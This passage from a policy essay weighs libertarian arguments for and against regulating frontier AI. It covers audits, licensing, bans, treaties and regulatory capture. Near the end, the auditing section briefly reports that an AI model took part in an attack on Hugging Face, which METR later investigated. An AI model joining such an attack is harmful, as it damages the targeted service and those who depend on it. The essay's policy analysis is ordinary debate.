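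Illinois and New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. Anthropic earns $3 million in about twenty minutes, based on Sacra's estimate of $80 billion a year. These fines are certainly not too harsh for the danger, and they may be too small to deter anyone.

The laws' exemptions are harder to justify on the basis of rights. A company with $400 million in revenue could train an equally dangerous model without an audit, although the people it endangered would have the same complaint. New York exempts qualifying academic research, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Illinois bill also leaves out risks from the federal government's lawful activities, although a death caused by a government's model would be just as bad as one caused by a company's.

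California has tried a less coercive approach to audits. Laws the governor signed in September 2026 don't require developers to obtain an audit, but obtaining one can reduce their liability (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Libertarians would probably welcome this but dislike that the scheme will also forbid unregistered auditors to sell their services. The governor has since ordered officials to consider placing inspectors inside frontier companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch".

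The White House accord of September 2026 involves no coercion. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, use external auditors and have a board committee oversee the results. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes the accord as a voluntary, nonbinding pledge. If every developer made and kept such promises, and that made the danger small enough, state coercion would be unnecessary and therefore impermissible. But signatories can back out. The companies could make the pledge binding without new regulation by turning it into a contract, which even a minimal state would enforce, but the contract wouldn't bind a company that refused to sign.

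### Insurance and licences

Compulsory insurance seems milder than licensing because a company, rather than the state, makes the final decision. But since insurers don't yet offer cover for the largest AI disasters, requiring it now would amount to a ban. Nozick asked in passing whether people could insure against owing more compensation than they could afford, but he didn't answer. A libertarian might let developers post a bond instead.

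A licence for training runs is a bigger step because officials can refuse it. From 2027, Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This is closer to a register than a licence, because the engrossed bill doesn't appear to let officials reject a developer that files and pays. According to Tam, members of both parties in Congress have proposed tests before release and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems.

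The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and, where necessary, ask their makers to restrict or withdraw them. Yet its definition of these models, which METR's *frontier ai regulations* quotes, excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Act may therefore not cover dangers that arise during training or testing. New York and Illinois deal with this stage by making large developers submit summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

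If training runs impose a serious risk, requiring evidence of safety before they begin is a form of defence. Developers whose models would have been harmless have the strongest complaint, because licensing delays them too. The state could reduce the burden by publishing its criteria, deciding within a fixed time and requiring licences only for runs large enough to be dangerous. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations is a crude way to identify those runs, because it depends on a model's size and training rather than its abilities.

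### Bans and treaties

A ban passes the necessity test only if licensing couldn't make training runs safe enough, which may be the case. If no evaluation can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, honest regulators would have to refuse every application, and licensing would amount to a ban. A pause would be less coercive if it ended automatically after, say, two years unless officials could show that the danger remained.

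Because a model trained anywhere could kill people everywhere, some people want an international halt. Yudkowsky's organisation has drafted a treaty that would put the specialised chips used to train and run large models in a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. He points out that a rule against spending billions of dollars on an illegal data centre would add very little to what most people are already forbidden to do. That is true of the people the rule would bind directly, but many others would lose products they wanted to buy.

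*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI, partly because the right to life requires governments to protect people. Most libertarians deny that the right to life includes a right to protection, so they would reject this reason, but they could still support the regulation.

A treaty binds only the countries that sign it, as a contract binds companies, so force against a country that never signed has to be justified as self-defence. Yudkowsky would have governments negotiate first and state plainly what they would do, so that nobody miscalculated. If that failed, he would have them destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons, even in a nuclear-armed country such as North Korea.

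An airstrike on a foreign training run could do harm on the same scale as the danger it was meant to prevent. Suppose the run has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, or 8 million expected deaths. If the strike had a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, it would cause 20 million expected deaths, more than the run itself. If the run had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the strike would prevent more expected deaths than it caused. Even then, most of the war's victims would have had nothing to do with the run, so Nozick's formula wouldn't justify harming them. Supporters of the strike would need an exception for catastrophes, or an answer to Nozick's question about innocent shields.

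### Watching everyone

Someone who is not training a dangerous model threatens no harm, so *H* is zero and the formula permits no defensive force against her. Only a catastrophe exception like Huemer's could justify monitoring her, and at present such monitoring would fail the necessity test because governments have narrower options. An early version of California's SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters investigate prospective customers, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down customers' models, according to Baker McKenzie, a law firm. The governor vetoed the final bill in 2024. Under such a rule, only the customers of a small number of data centres would be monitored.

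### The liberty on the other side

Developers and their customers have a right to trade, but not to endanger other people. A quarry may sell stone to any willing buyer, but its contracts don't entitle it to blast rocks onto a public road. The state should therefore leave developers free to sell models that pose no serious risk, and it has no reason to punish customers for wanting better models.

The Illinois law also forbids developers from making contracts that stop employees responsible for safety from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. An engineer might willingly promise silence in exchange for higher pay, so the ban restricts her freedom as well as her employer's. Still, a libertarian who would refuse to enforce a promise to conceal a planned murder could also refuse to enforce a promise to conceal a serious risk to everyone's life.

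Researchers have a strong claim to publish their ideas. A paper describing a more efficient way to train models harms nobody unless someone uses it recklessly or maliciously, and the state can stop that person without censoring the paper. But the state may prevent someone from publishing a trained model if the model might cause a catastrophe without anyone else doing wrong, because anyone can run a copy and it is impossible to recall every copy.

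Necessity, the requirement that the state use no more force than it needs, gives some protection to people who hope to gain from AI, even when a project is dangerous. Suppose a two-month safety review and a two-year pause would each reduce a training run's risk to an acceptable level. If the state chose the pause, a patient who could have lived long enough to benefit after the review, but not after the pause, would have good reason to object that the review would have been enough.

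## Would governments use this power well?

The last step of the five-step argument is that the state would do more good than harm. But governments could be entitled to restrain AI developers and still make the danger worse. Similarly, a drunk taxi passenger may have every right to grab the wheel if the driver is about to hit a crowd, but he may steer into a bigger one. Public choice theory gives libertarians specific reasons to expect governments to make the danger worse.

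### How regulation goes wrong

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists now call regulatory capture. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since its creation in 1938. A captured AI regulator might approve models from companies its officials knew and delay approval for newcomers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more than officials do. Officials who recognise that they know too little ask the same companies for advice.

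Another economist, Bruce Yandle, described in 1983 how moral campaigners can become allied with people who profit from a rule. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. In AI, the Baptists would be people who fear extinction, and the bootlegger would be a large developer that wanted rules too expensive for its rivals. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, adds that campaigners can shape how lawmakers understand an unfamiliar technology, which gives industry lobbyists a chance to bend the resulting rules.

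The Baptists in Yandle's theory may still be right, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous if a competitor would profit from its delay. But a rule that the competitor helped to write may do more to delay the model than to reduce the danger.

Small groups with a lot at stake also tend to defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule costs each of 340 million Americans $1 a year and gives five companies $68 million each. The companies will hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will write a letter to save a dollar. With safety rules, by contrast, a few developers bear most of the cost and everyone shares the benefit. So a libertarian who relies on this theory should expect governments to regulate frontier AI too little as well as too much.

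Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. Dean Ball, the AI policy writer, points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI threatens the income of teachers, lawyers, media companies and many other professions. He told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that such groups would use a central AI regulator to protect jobs, and cited laws that block AI mental health services. An agency that lawmakers created to prevent mass death might then spend much of its time on job protection, such as deciding whether a chatbot may draft a will.

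### Who influences AI policy?

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for signs of capture through 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They conducted the interviews in January and February that year. Most of the experts were American, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers defined capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes failed lobbying and good laws that companies happened to want.

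Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. In Stigler's airline case, by contrast, strict rules kept competitors out. Only three interviews touched on competition, and in one of them an economist said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. The most common concern, raised in 15 interviews, was that companies set the agenda, for example by telling lawmakers that regulation would help China win an arms race. Lobbying came up in 13 interviews and influence over academics in 10.

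One expert recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left to join Microsoft. Microsoft then became the only company with two representatives at the senator's first forum on AI. Even so, most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American policy. The sample was small, and the researchers found some of the experts through acquaintances, so the study is better evidence of what well-informed people feared than of how much capture had occurred.

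Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They acknowledge that this count doesn't measure how much capture occurs. They also treat the claim that regulation stifles innovation as a common way to rationalise capture. Libertarians will object that the claim is often true, and that people who make it may sincerely believe it.

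In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower worry, that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. They examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know. But a company that can meet privately with officials may not need to cite evidence in its public comments.

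### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a political group that wants light AI regulation, had $125 million for the congressional elections of November 2026, from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First Action, a group on the other side, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

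A libertarian might suspect Anthropic of being a bootlegger, a company that supports regulation because it stands to profit. The laws that New York and Illinois have passed count against this, because their heaviest duties fall on the largest developers, including Anthropic, which would be a poor way to keep out small competitors. But one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their rivals have to spend money catching up.

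The election results don't show that money simply buys policy. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Its best-known victory was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Brockman then withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for a candidate for governor who later supported state AI regulation.

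Public anger can also make up for each voter having little at stake. Two thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats across the country winning after they campaigned against the industry. But much of the anger was about data centres, which 43 cities voted to restrict, and keeping a data centre out of one town doesn't prevent a dangerous training run in another.

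Money is probably most useful for blocking laws. As NDTV Profit explains, a federal law has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, so opponents only need to win at one stage.

### Officials who do too much or too little

Even an honest official has incentives that differ from the public's. A drug regulator who approves a harmful medicine will face the victims' families on television. If she delays a good one, the people who die waiting will never know she could have saved them, so she has a reason to be too cautious. But caution is sometimes right. Birhane and colleagues mention thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects and deaths in thousands of babies. The United States avoided most of this harm because one official, Frances Kelsey, kept refusing to approve the drug without better evidence.

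An AI regulator would have similar incentives for modest disasters but almost the opposite ones for extinction. Suppose an official thinks that a model has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If she approves it, there is a 99% chance that she will look sensible, and otherwise nobody will be left to hold her responsible. If she refuses, the company will complain to her minister. Like the developer, she would bear only a tiny part of the loss. So regulators may be too lenient about extinction risk, which is the best argument for having them, even if they are too strict about chatbots that give bad advice.

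US regulators of nuclear power have been both too lax and too strict. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and critics accused it of neglecting safety. In 1974 Congress split the two jobs and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After 1978, the commission approved no reactor construction until 2012. The two Georgia reactors it approved that year cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and started operating about seven years late.

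Besides regulation, the causes included slower growth in demand for electricity after the early 1970s, rising interest rates, and expensive mistakes by the contractors in Georgia. Still, utilities used coal to produce much of the electricity that nuclear plants would have supplied, and coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. An agency whose only job was to prevent reactor accidents had little reason to consider those deaths.

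*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) notes that American officials also turned the government's AI evaluator from a safety institute into a centre for standards and innovation. The paper argues that nobody can assume a government's goals will match the goal of safety.

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments gain powers during a crisis and give back only some of them afterwards. For example, the United States began making employers deduct income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War, and it still does. A pause on AI development could last just as long, because nobody can prove that the danger has passed, and the officials who enforce the pause would lose their jobs if it ended.

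### Is the state the greater danger?

Peter Thiel, the libertarian investor who co-founded PayPal, fears a single world government, which he compares to the Antichrist and considers a worse outcome than bad regulation. *EA as Antichrist*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the interviewer Peter Robinson's summary of Thiel's view that everyone worries about nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, but not enough about world government. The essay also sets out an argument for accepting more risk from technology: economic stagnation leads people to fight over limited resources, and AI seems to be the only likely source of rapid growth soon, so restricting it could itself lead to violence.

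In a speech at the Oxford Union, Thiel criticised research on existential risk and blamed stagnation partly on scientists' fear of their own inventions. The best-known reply is *There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (2023), written for Vox by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge. Belfield says people in his field want to speed up defensive technologies, such as faster vaccine production, relative to dangerous ones, rather than slow everything down. He argues that neither individual action nor the market can deal with existential risks, which also require domestic safety tests and international treaties. He mentions that Thiel bought 193 acres in New Zealand as a refuge, which would be little help against extinction.

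Belfield's essay is a good answer to the complaint about stagnation, but he doesn't discuss world government or show that governments would do better than markets. He calls nuclear weapons in many ways the original existential risk, and governments built them. The arms control treaties he praises restrained a danger that governments had created.

Thiel's fear is most relevant to an international ban. A law that requires companies in Illinois to hire auditors doesn't bring a world government much closer. A body that could inspect every large data centre on earth, and use force against countries that refused, would have some of the powers of a world government. It might also want to keep the most capable AI systems for itself, since they would help it stay in charge. A treaty that limited the inspectors to counting chips, and let each country withdraw, would be less dangerous but easier to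 evade.

Ball predicts in Hyperdimensional that American security agencies will try to seize control of frontier AI once they understand what it can do, and keep it for themselves and whomever they favour. He cites a dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic as an early sign. He calls a state monopoly "the ultimate dystopia to avoid" because he thinks it would give the government an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and deny everyone else the science and economic growth he expects from AI.

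A monopoly would also remove a check that private development provides. The state can stop a company from training a dangerous model, but if the state trains the model in secret, its own officials decide whether the risk is acceptable, and citizens may never find out that they were in danger.

### Comparing flawed institutions

These failures are real, but they don't show that the state should do nothing. The economist Harold Demsetz complained in 1969 that people who found a flaw in a market often compared it with an ideal government instead of the one they had. Critics of government can make the reverse mistake by comparing it with an ideal market. Markets price the danger from AI badly, so leaving developers alone also means relying on a flawed institution.

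Suppose that without regulation AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction. A regulator would have a 60% chance of halving this risk, a 30% chance of changing nothing, and a 10% chance of doubling it, perhaps by driving developers to a country with no rules. The average risk with regulation would be 0.8%, so regulation is worthwhile even though it may backfire. If the chance of halving the risk were only 40% and the chance of doubling it 30%, the average would be 1.1%, and the state shouldn't regulate. Nobody knows the true figures, but the example shows that a list of government failures isn't enough to decide whether the state should regulate.

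Supporters of regulation can add that governments can repeal a bad rule, while nobody can reverse extinction. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required leading developers to share safety test results, lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it. The Civil Aeronautics Board survived much longer, but Congress ended its control over routes and fares in 1978, and new airlines soon appeared. Repeal comes too late for patients who have died waiting for a cure, but it stops the mistake from continuing.

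A lasting tyranny might be irreversible too. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police who would obey them, and many fell when those people refused. A government whose AI systems did the spying and shooting might never face that problem. In the earlier example, a regulator that lowered the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.8% but created a 0.3% chance of permanent tyranny would leave people facing a combined risk of 1.1%, which is worse if the two outcomes are about equally bad. So the argument from reversibility supports rules that a later legislature could undo, such as audits and licences, rather than giving one government agency sole control of the most powerful systems.

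### Will the state intervene anyway?

Ball's most practical argument is that libertarians can't keep the state out of AI, because security agencies won't ignore a technology that could serve as a weapon. Sceptics of government can only help define the state's role early or let the agencies define it later. An essay from the Mises Institute predicts instead that war, debt and paper money will have destroyed governments as we know them before superintelligence arrives. Libertarians would be unwise to rely on that prediction, given how quickly AI is improving.

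Ball's argument is mainly about tactics, because predicting that the state will act doesn't show that it has the right to. A householder who expects a burglary might leave out some cash so that the burglar won't wreck the house, but this gives the burglar no right to the cash. The argument is easier for libertarians to accept when the rule only restrains companies that impose a serious risk, since their principles don't forbid such a rule.

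A limited government role may also grow. Mondaq reports that nine days after California's governor signed the laws on AI auditors, he moved some of their deadlines forward by about a year and asked experts how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. One reader of Ball's essay similarly worried that a White House plan to review models before release might begin as a light check and become full control.

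Ball himself has warned against acting too soon. He told Wiblin in September 2025 that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules can commit a society to an approach that later proves wrong. He opposed California's SB 1047 on those grounds in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later, after new reasoning models impressed him. His two positions are compatible if lawmakers start with measures that would be useful in almost any future, such as requiring companies to disclose how they handle risks. They are harder to reconcile for licensing, because officials may lose the chance to limit it if they wait but may write the wrong limits if they hurry.

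### Can safeguards keep the power narrow?

Lawmakers can reduce these dangers by writing a narrow statute. A regulator with authority only over mass-casualty risks from frontier models could do little to help lawyers stop chatbots from drafting wills. Ball would have the statute identify the companies it covers by their spending on research and development instead of the number of calculations in a training run. That spending is tax-deductible, so companies record it carefully and tend to overstate it. But a narrow law may omit a danger that nobody foresaw, and amending it means overcoming the same opponents again.

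Expiry dates address Higgs's problem by changing what happens if legislators do nothing. A bad law would lapse unless its supporters could win a renewal in both houses of Congress, whereas without an expiry date its critics would have to win a repeal there. But good laws would lapse in the same way, so companies that want no regulation would only have to block renewal, which is a serious drawback if the danger is still growing. Expiry dates also may not achieve much when legislators are frightened. Congress set several of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, but kept renewing them. The best known, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapsed only in 2020. Expiry dates therefore seem better suited to a pause or ban, which does the most damage if it lasts too long, than to a requirement to report accidents.

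Private auditors could keep officials at a distance from developers. Ball compares these auditors to bank supervisors, who examine how a business manages its risks and tell it what to fix. He would have the government charter and check the auditors. A sponsor of one of California's laws said the industry would "grade its own homework" without independent auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

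Companies could capture auditors too. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website. METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. An investigator that depends on a company for its tools has a reason not to offend it, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were biased. California will forbid auditors to check their own earlier work, or to accept work if a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also won't be allowed to assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same matters at the company within the previous year.

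These rules are sensible, but auditors would still be tempted to please the developers who hire them. Because an audit can reduce a developer's liability in California, developers will have a reason to look for a lenient auditor. The government could assign auditors at random and pay them from a fee on all large developers. Libertarians might dislike the fee, but auditors would no longer depend on the developers they audit for business.

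Courts can protect developers from officials who act on rumours, and the public from officials who ignore the law. A developer could demand to see the evidence against it and win damages for an unjustified closure. But judges know even less about AI than regulators do, and officials can learn to satisfy a court without changing their minds. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. The study's author thought the agencies were building a record they could defend in court.

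Courts would be weakest against the security agencies that Ball fears, because those agencies can keep much of the evidence secret. Lawmakers could at least require the government's own frontier models to pass the same audits as private ones. The auditors would have security clearance and a duty to report to the legislature. A law that exempted those models would leave the public unprotected from the government, which can write the rules for the AI it develops.
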